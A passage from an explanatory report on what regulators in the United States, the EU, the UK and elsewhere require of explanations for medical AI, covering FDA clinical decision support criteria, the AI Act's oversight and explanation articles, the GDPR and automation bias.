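Neither the studies of the Epic model nor MASAI compared the same outputs with and without an explanation, so they do not show whether explanations prevent errors in routine care. A screening programme could test this by randomly hiding the outlines from some radiologists, but the trial might need millions of women. Haag's averages for explained and unexplained advice suggest that outlines might account for roughly a sixth of the extra cancers found in MASAI. If so, radiologists would find about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when they saw the outlines and 6.17 when they did not. The trial would need about 1.8 million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

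A smaller study could follow only the examinations in which the radiologist's reading differed from the software's result, and use later diagnoses to see which was right.

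## What regulators in the United States ask for

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has no general rule that medical AI must be explainable, although technical papers often state that it does. A product that the FDA reviews can be a black box. Explanation matters mainly at an earlier stage, when a company works out whether its software legally counts as a medical device, because software that lets doctors examine the reasons for its recommendations can fall outside the FDA's oversight.

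### The four criteria in the Cures Act

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. One is clinical decision support, software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the subject, interprets the four criteria that such software must meet:

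1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
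4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

No program that reads scans can meet the first criterion. The FDA counts X-rays, ultrasound, tissue slides and skin photographs as medical images, and treats even measuring a nodule as analysis. CheXNet would therefore be a device if a company sold it for diagnosis. A better explanation couldn't change that, because the criterion concerns the software's input. One of the FDA's examples, in Innolitics' transcript *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), is a program that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image. It fails the first two criteria, which makes it a device. Doctors can still review the basis for its list, since the FDA tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion not mentioned.

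The second criterion covers the kind of facts that doctors discuss with each other or with patients, such as symptoms, a diagnosis or a single blood glucose result. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor doesn't qualify, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan it describes does not.

Software that lists treatment options meets the third criterion, but software that gives a specific diagnosis or instruction doesn't, because the FDA thinks it directs the doctor's judgement. Software that gives recommendations to patients also fails, so consumer apps can't use this exclusion, however good their explanations are.

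The FDA recommends that a company meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's purpose, users and inputs, and by explaining in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. Doctors should be able to judge whether the data used for this represent their own patients. Most of this information is about the product, but the FDA also wants the output to include relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected data, and says it helps doctors to see how the software applied its logic to that patient. The FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software, although companies may satisfy the law in other ways.

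A black-box model could probably meet this criterion. The FDA lists machine learning among the approaches that a company can summarise, and a feature attribution might show which facts influenced a recommendation. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases, but its guidance contains no test of whether the listed facts drove the output, so an unfaithful explanation might be enough to meet the criterion.

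### Two products for use after a mammogram

Suppose two programs, both similar to examples in the FDA's guidance, help doctors decide what to do after a mammogram. One uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to list follow-up options. The other analyses the mammogram itself, highlights abnormalities and rates their severity.

| Criterion | Program that reads the report | Program that reads the mammogram |
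|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images or signals | Meets it | Fails |
| 2. Uses medical information | Meets it | Fails |
| 3. Gives recommendations to a professional | Meets it by listing options | Fails by giving a specific diagnostic output |
| 4. Allows independent review | Fails until the company discloses more | The FDA's example assumes that it meets this |

In the FDA's example of the first program, the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and disclosed its overall performance. The program still fails the fourth criterion for three reasons. Doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record or the report. They don't know enough about the training and validation data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. They also can't see which key variables influenced the recommendations.

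If the company filled these gaps, the program would presumably no longer count as a device. The second company would have to follow device rules even if it provided a perfect explanation for every image.

A company that explains its software's recommendations can avoid an FDA review of whether they are any good. This exemption is reasonable only if doctors who can review the basis for advice also catch its errors. The experiments give little support for that assumption. For example, dermatology physicians using CORA often abandoned right answers when a citation seemed to support wrong advice. As a safeguard, the law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring software back under device rules if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. A more direct safeguard would be to test, before granting the exemption, whether doctors who see the software's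 reasons reject its wrong recommendations.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction. The law firm Cooley calls the updates incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software* contains the older text, which can be compared with the new version to see what changed.

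| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third criterion | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some long-term risk scores |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth |
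| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under the third criterion | Discussed under the fourth |
| Description of the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include its logic or methods |

The change on single recommendations creates a category of software that is legally a device but for which the FDA does not enforce device requirements. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Deciding when only one option is appropriate is difficult, because several antibiotics can often treat the same infection.

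Risk scores fit this policy awkwardly, because a probability is not a treatment option. Even so, the FDA's examples include a program that predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain how small changes would bring the program back under oversight. It would fail the first two criteria if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance, and the fourth if it predicted events in the next 24 hours, because a doctor would probably not have time to review the basis for the prediction.

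Removing time-critical decisions from the third criterion has little practical effect, because the same software still fails the fourth. The law firm Covington reaches a similar conclusion in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples suggest only rough limits. A prediction for the next 24 hours is too urgent, while an estimate of the risk of death within 90 days of a lung transplant is not.

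Sepsis alarms clearly count as urgent. The guidance lists software as a device if it detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and alerts staff, which is the kind of job the Epic model does. Showing reasons beside each alert wouldn't change that classification, because the FDA doubts that staff would have time to assess them.

The FDA also changed its account of automation bias. In 2022 it argued that people are more likely to accept a single output than to choose critically from a list. The 2026 version drops this argument, which was doubtful because many radiologists followed GPT-4's ranked lists when the lists were wrong. The FDA still says that urgency increases automation bias, citing a 2004 conference paper from an aeronautics institute. Experiments in hospitals could test whether explanations help hurried doctors.

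### What the FDA reviews in a device

The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, and asks for more evidence when a device could do more harm. As Babic and colleagues observed, most AI devices only had to show substantial equivalence to an existing one. A company's application may cover several matters:

- **Performance:** how accurate the device is, and for which patients.
- **Labelling:** what the device is for, how to use it and what its limits are.
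- **Human factors:** whether the intended users can operate the device and understand its output without making dangerous mistakes.
- **Planned changes:** which updates the company expects to make and how it will test them.

An explanation could matter most under human factors, where testing with users might reveal, for instance, that radiologists mistake the soft edge of a heat map for the outline of a tumour. But a company can describe a device's accuracy, instructions and planned updates without being able to explain why the model gave one patient a score of 0.85.

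The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for its advisory committee, described the non-generative models that developers already use in devices as generally reproducible, "even if not fully explainable or transparent". By September 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, MedTech Dive reported. That number doesn't show how many are black boxes, but together with the FDA's description it is hard to reconcile with a general requirement for explanation.

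The FDA encourages companies to disclose how their models work. In 2024, it joined the Canadian and British regulators in publishing transparency principles for machine-learning devices. Under these principles, companies should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. That last condition implies that not every device must have an understandable logic. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices (transcribed by Innolitics) refers to the principles as part of its approach to managing a device throughout its life. Even final FDA guidance generally isn't binding, so a recommendation to explain a model is not a legal duty.

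A predetermined change control plan lets a company make updates that the FDA has already agreed to without applying again each time. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans emerged as early as 2020, several years before Congress formally authorised them. A plan can specify the tests that a new version has to pass, and it may do more for safety than an explanation of each output. This matters for products like Transpara, which has changed since the MASAI trial.

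### Information about predictive tools in health records

Hospitals also get predictive tools from the suppliers of their electronic record systems. A federal rule published in January 2024 covered the tools that come with certified systems, whether or not the FDA regards them as devices. It required suppliers to give users 31 kinds of information about each predictive tool they provided, including its purpose, its inputs and how the developer had tested it.

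A supplier could comply with this transparency rule without explaining any patient's score. But this kind of disclosure might have revealed the problem with antibiotic orders in the Epic sepsis model before hospitals adopted it. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a broader reduction in its certification rules.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

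Generative AI is harder to test than a program like CheXNet, because users can ask it almost anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. In August 2026 the agency invited comments on how to deal with this problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not propose a change in policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring devices to market, describes it in detail.

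The FDA suggests judging software's risk by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The software may only give neutral information, or it may push the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely alone. Among programs that only give information, one that advises on hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while one that advises on whether to go to hospital with chest pain carries much more. Among programs that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

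In the FDA's view, a directive answer is no less directive because it tells users to talk to their doctor. Software for patients may also count as riskier because patients can't check its output. This resembles the reasoning behind the fourth Cures Act criterion, but here the user's ability to check an answer would affect how much evidence a company needs, not whether the software is a device.

The FDA proposes a competency assessment before sale, modelled on how physicians are trained and licensed. It would begin with benchmarks, large sets of standard tests that don't involve patient care. They would cover ten areas, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and performing consistently across groups of patients. One area covers false confidence, which the FDA would treat as a safety failure when the medical evidence is contested or out of date. Another covers communication,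 including automation bias.

The FDA wants to test the finished product as users will see it, so the test should include any reasons the product displays. Misleading hints swayed the leading models that Afolabi and colleagues tested, so a benchmark with only exam questions without such hints would miss a serious weakness. The test should also include cases in which the software gives a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, because users most need to catch these errors.

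After the benchmarks would come clinical confirmation, in one or more of five forms:

- running the software on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff
- having trained actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its answers in real cases
- conducting a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Most of these methods measure the quality of the software's answers, not the effect of any explanation that comes with them.

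The standard of comparison is also open. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. These standards can differ considerably. Suppose each clinician is right in 80% of cases and three of them vote, making their mistakes independently. The majority is right with probability

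0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A device that is right in 85% of cases would therefore be more accurate than the median clinician but less accurate than the panel. In practice the gap would be smaller, because some cases are hard for everyone.

### Testing before or after sale

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

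If a company tests 300 cases and finds no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if 20,000 patients used the product in the first month, about 200 would get a dangerous answer. Clinicians who reviewed a random sample of 200 conversations would have an 87% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer, provided they recognised it. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem, but only after many patients had been exposed to it.

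Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that studies before sale test only one version, can bankrupt a company and miss failures that nobody could predict. It has an obvious commercial interest, but the point about versions is sound, especially if the supplier of the underlying language model can change the model without involving the device maker. The FDA suggests that these suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. Reviewers might learn about a model's training data and known failures from such a filing without its individual answers becoming any easier to explain.

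Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical. She notes that the FDA has previously offered, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, to accept evidence gathered after sale, but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as essentially new names for existing kinds of testing. She also complains that the FDA doesn't discuss how companies should set the design requirements that would determine a pass mark.

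Covington also finds that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence it would expect at each level of risk, how those levels relate to the three existing device classes, or which generative products are devices. Formal policy could take months or years.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics points to a product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The spokesperson and Innolitics may be defining the term differently. Innolitics says that the UpDoc product converses with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath, and in its 2024 committee paper the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function.

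Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the attention to monitoring. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but says this doesn't always happen. She is also worried about people using commercial chatbots for health advice, which the FDA does not currently oversee. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the same article, said many medical technology companies are concentrating on administrative tools and other products that device rules don't cover.

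## What regulators in Europe and elsewhere ask for

European law comes closer than American law to requiring explanations of medical AI, but it mostly requires information that helps a hospital interpret a model's output rather than an account of how the model produced it. The main duties for medical devices don't apply until August 2028. Patients have a stronger claim to an explanation when software makes a decision about them without real human involvement.

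### Which medical software is high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all industries, puts many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Medical software can be high-risk because it needs an outside safety check under one of the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include the EU's rules on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage or pricing health insurance.

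In Europe, independent organisations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national regulators, published guidance on the Act with the EU's AI Board. Under that guidance, any AI device that needs a notified body's check is high-risk (MDCG, 2025). Devices in classes IIa, IIb and III need the check, but most in class I, the lowest risk class, do not. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or above, so CheXNet would be high-risk if a company sold it in Europe. Adding an explanation wouldn't change that, whereas in the United States an explanation can help exempt some software from device rules altogether.

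MDCG treats devices that a hospital makes for its own use as not high-risk under the Act, because no notified body checks them. Unless Annex III covers the way it uses the alarm, a hospital that writes its own sepsis alarm could therefore avoid the Act's duties on interpretation and oversight, even though a fault would be just as dangerous to patients as one in an alarm it bought.

For other devices, the AI Act and the device rules apply together. The device rules require clinical evidence but don't explicitly address risks specific to AI, so the Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Manufacturers can cover both laws in one set of technical documents. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the guidance describes transparency as contributing to explainability, although disclosing information about a product doesn't explain how it reached a particular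 output. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Interpreting the output and overseeing the system

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which usually means the hospital. The manufacturer has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

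- the system's purpose and its tested accuracy
- known circumstances that could make it less accurate or more dangerous
- its performance for particular groups of patients, when appropriate
- updates that the manufacturer has planned in advance
- the measures for human oversight

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any technical ability to provide information that explains an output. CheXNet's maker could probably comply without a heat map by explaining what an output of 0.85 means, how often such outputs are right and what information the network doesn't receive. If the product did include a heat map, Article 13 wouldn't specifically require the maker to test whether the map was faithful to the model. But the instructions must be correct, so a company that presented an untested map as the model's reasoning might be in breach.

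This kind of disclosure can prevent harm even if it doesn't explain individual outputs. For example, Epic warns that its newer sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and staff can act on that warning without knowing how the model works.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help people interpret the output. It also requires that staff be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the AI Act names.

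Awareness is a weak protection, since ChatGPT's errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their AI training. In July 2026, the EU also softened a separate duty to train staff. Companies and hospitals must now help their staff learn about AI, but they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

The practical demands of Article 14 depend largely on how strictly regulators read the word "effectively". A notified body could ask the manufacturer to show intended users some cases with wrong outputs and report how many they overrode. Suppose 30 radiologists each read 20 such cases with a heat map and override the output in 240 of the 600 readings. Human oversight would then have stopped only 40% of the errors. Testing a second group without the heat map would show whether the map had helped. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.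 The technical standards that should fill in the details are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the duties.

### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the person affected by a decision, rather than the hospital, the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also applies when a human made the decision, as long as it was based on the system's output.

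The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, with an exception for critical infrastructure. A patient whose X-ray CheXNet had misread would therefore have no claim if the software were high-risk only because it was a medical device. A patient whom triage software had sent to the back of the queue would probably have a claim. The hospital might tell her that the software rated her as low-risk because of her pulse, temperature and reported symptoms, and that a nurse agreed. This answer describes the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision, and the hospital may be able to give it without explaining the model's calculations in detail.

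BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. That would be a more demanding standard. The triage patient, for instance, would need to know which temperature the software had used so that she could point out a wrong reading.

Annex III may also cover more than it appears to. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the draft confirms emergency triage software can also be a medical device. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that systems that infer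 a patient's health from signals such as heart tracings, brain waves or gait would count as biometric categorisation, which is in Annex III. If the final guidelines keep this interpretation, Article 86 could reach a good deal of diagnostic software, but not programs that read X-rays.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by a year, to August 2028. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

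| Provision | Medical devices it reaches | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, interpreting outputs | AI devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | AI devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explaining decisions | Only those with a use listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |

Patients probably can't rely on the Article 86 right to an explanation before 2 December 2027, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until then. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives an earlier start date for the right itself, August 2026, which the amendments didn't change.

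In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving the device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament rejected this on 7 May 2026. Only machinery was moved to Section B. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says the choice of section would not have changed what developers have to do, because the same requirements would have moved into the device rules. Whether that held would have depended on how faithfully the Commission copied them.

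The duties for devices could change again before they apply, because a separate revision of the device rules is still going through the legislature. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support limiting the Act's application to devices. The Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, says this revision is critical to addressing its remaining concerns.

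Even without that revision, the Commission can narrow the duties. By August 2027 it has to specify where existing device rules already give equal or better protection, so that manufacturers needn't meet the same requirement twice. Articles 13 and 14 are among the provisions it may limit. The overall level of protection must not fall, and the device rules have no close equivalent to the clause on automation bias, so there would be little justification for limiting that clause.

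Older products get a further exemption. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, and it may take a ruling to decide which public hospitals this covers. The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to leave old designs unchanged, and products with known weaknesses can stay in use for years, as Epic's original sepsis model did.

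### Automated decisions under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers systems whether or not they are classed as high-risk. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only in limited circumstances. The rules are tighter for health data, where a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Under Article 15, the patient can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

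The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be acceptable. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

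The agency couldn't refuse just because its method was a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. A hospital that bought a proprietary risk score would face the same problem, so it would be wise to have its contract with the supplier guarantee access to the necessary information.

Suppose a hospital's software predicts each patient's risk of an emergency return within 30 days and automatically books a nurse's visit for every patient whose risk is at least 20%. A woman with heart failure scores 17%, gets no visit and asks why. The hospital could tell her that the software used her age, her kidney results and one emergency admission in the past year, and that a second admission would have raised her risk to 22% and got her a visit. A list of the model's weights wouldn't satisfy the Court. If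 she had in fact been admitted a second time in another city, she could ask the hospital to correct the record and run the score again.

This is a counterfactual explanation, which the hospital can get by changing one input and rerunning the model. A LIME explanation would be riskier because it describes a simple imitation of the model rather than the procedure actually applied. The ruling therefore gives faithfulness some legal weight, although the Court didn't say how to test for it.

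Most hospital scores only advise a doctor, so the GDPR's special rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. European data protection authorities have warned that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. That case concerned lending, and it isn't settled how far the reasoning extends to a doctor who nearly always follows a sepsis score. Records of how often the doctor overrides the score would be useful evidence either way.

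A patient's right to an explanation is strongest when no doctor is involved. A woman harmed because her doctor trusted a model's wrong output could still request her records, but she might not be entitled to an explanation of the model's logic.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the United Kingdom, treats interpretability as part of safety and usability. It has no general rule that a device must explain each output. In 2022 it announced Project Glass Box, which was to examine how AI's opacity affects a device's safety and effectiveness. It was one of the three regulators that issued the 2024 transparency principles.

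The MHRA has also examined explanations in its AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators work through the difficulties of real products. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on new rules. The commission's recommendations, planned for 2026, would not by themselves oblige manufacturers to explain anything.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has its own safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that install the software. Both require a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and how staff will control it, and a clinical safety case, which contains the reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. The NHS wrote the standards for conventional software, and they don't define what evidence of interpretability is needed for an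 AI system.

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposed in November 2025 to add such evidence to the existing documents. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the proposal isn't NHS policy. It has five checkpoints:

| Stage | Evidence from explanations |
|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Which inputs influence the model most across all patients |
| Checking the model | Whether the reasons for individual outputs make clinical sense |
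| Clinical evaluation | Whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations |
| Controlling risks | A record linking the model's behaviour to each safety measure |
| Monitoring after release | Whether the explanations change over time |

In a simulated example, SHAP scores show that a sepsis model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count but little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer logs a risk that the model will miss unusual cases. The developers add data and retrain the model, and the scores then look more balanced.

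The first half of this is a sensible use of explanations, because the scores suggest a specific hazard that someone can investigate. The second half is less convincing, because more balanced scores don't show that the new model misses fewer patients. The developers could find that out by testing both versions on unusual cases. Reasons that make clinical sense also don't reliably indicate accuracy, as the audit of five skin classifiers suggested.

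Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can give unstable results and wants their output to support other tests rather than replace them. Nobody has tried the framework in a working hospital. A trial could give safety officers files on products with known faults, include explanation evidence in half of the files, and compare how many faults the officers found with and without it.

### International principles and South Korea

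The World Health Organization made transparency and explainability one of the six principles in its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health. It says AI should be explainable as far as possible, with explanations suited to the people receiving them. It accepts that explainability and accuracy may have to be traded off, but doesn't say how much accuracy a country should give up. Its 2023 advice for regulators concentrates on documentation, risk management, data quality and testing. The organisation can't impose either document on its members.

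The International Medical Device Regulators Forum published ten voluntary principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, building on a set that the American, Canadian and British regulators had issued in 2021. One principle recommends assessing the performance of the human and the AI together, in the setting where they will work, instead of testing the model alone. This comes closer than any of the laws to addressing whether explanations make care safer. A manufacturer that followed it properly would find out if a heat map was making radiologists worse at catching errors, although the principle doesn't specifically call for a comparison with and without the explanation. Another principle calls for giving users clear, essential information.

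South Korea has gone further in requiring explanations by law. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, treats AI in medical devices as "high-impact". Operators of such systems must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in development, as far as is technically feasible. A company can argue that a faithful explanation of a deep network isn't feasible, so the duty may be weakest for the models that are hardest to understand. A company might also meet the duty with a plausible explanation that nobody has tested.

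### The rules compared

The table shows what regulators asked for as of December 2026. In the last column, "proof" means evidence that people make better decisions with the explanation than without it.

| Jurisdiction | What must be explained | To whom | Is proof that the explanation helps required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, devices | No general duty to explain single outputs | Not applicable | No |
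| United States, software exempt from device rules | The basis for each recommendation | Health professionals | No |
| EU, AI Act Articles 13 and 14 (devices from August 2028) | How to interpret and oversee the system, with explanation features where applicable | Hospitals and the staff who oversee the system | No, though oversight must be effective |
| EU, AI Act Article 86 | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, for Annex III uses | The person affected | No |
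| EU, GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied in a solely automated decision | The person affected | No, though the explanation must be intelligible |
| United Kingdom, device rules and NHS standards | No general duty to explain single outputs, but manufacturers and hospitals must document risks | Regulators, hospitals and safety officers | No |
| World Health Organization (guidance only) | AI systems, as far as possible | Anyone who needs to understand them, including clinicians and patients | No |
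| Device regulators' forum (principles only) | Essential information about the product | Users | No, though it recommends testing the human and the AI together |
| South Korea | Results, main criteria and an overview of the data, as far as feasible | Users and people affected | No |
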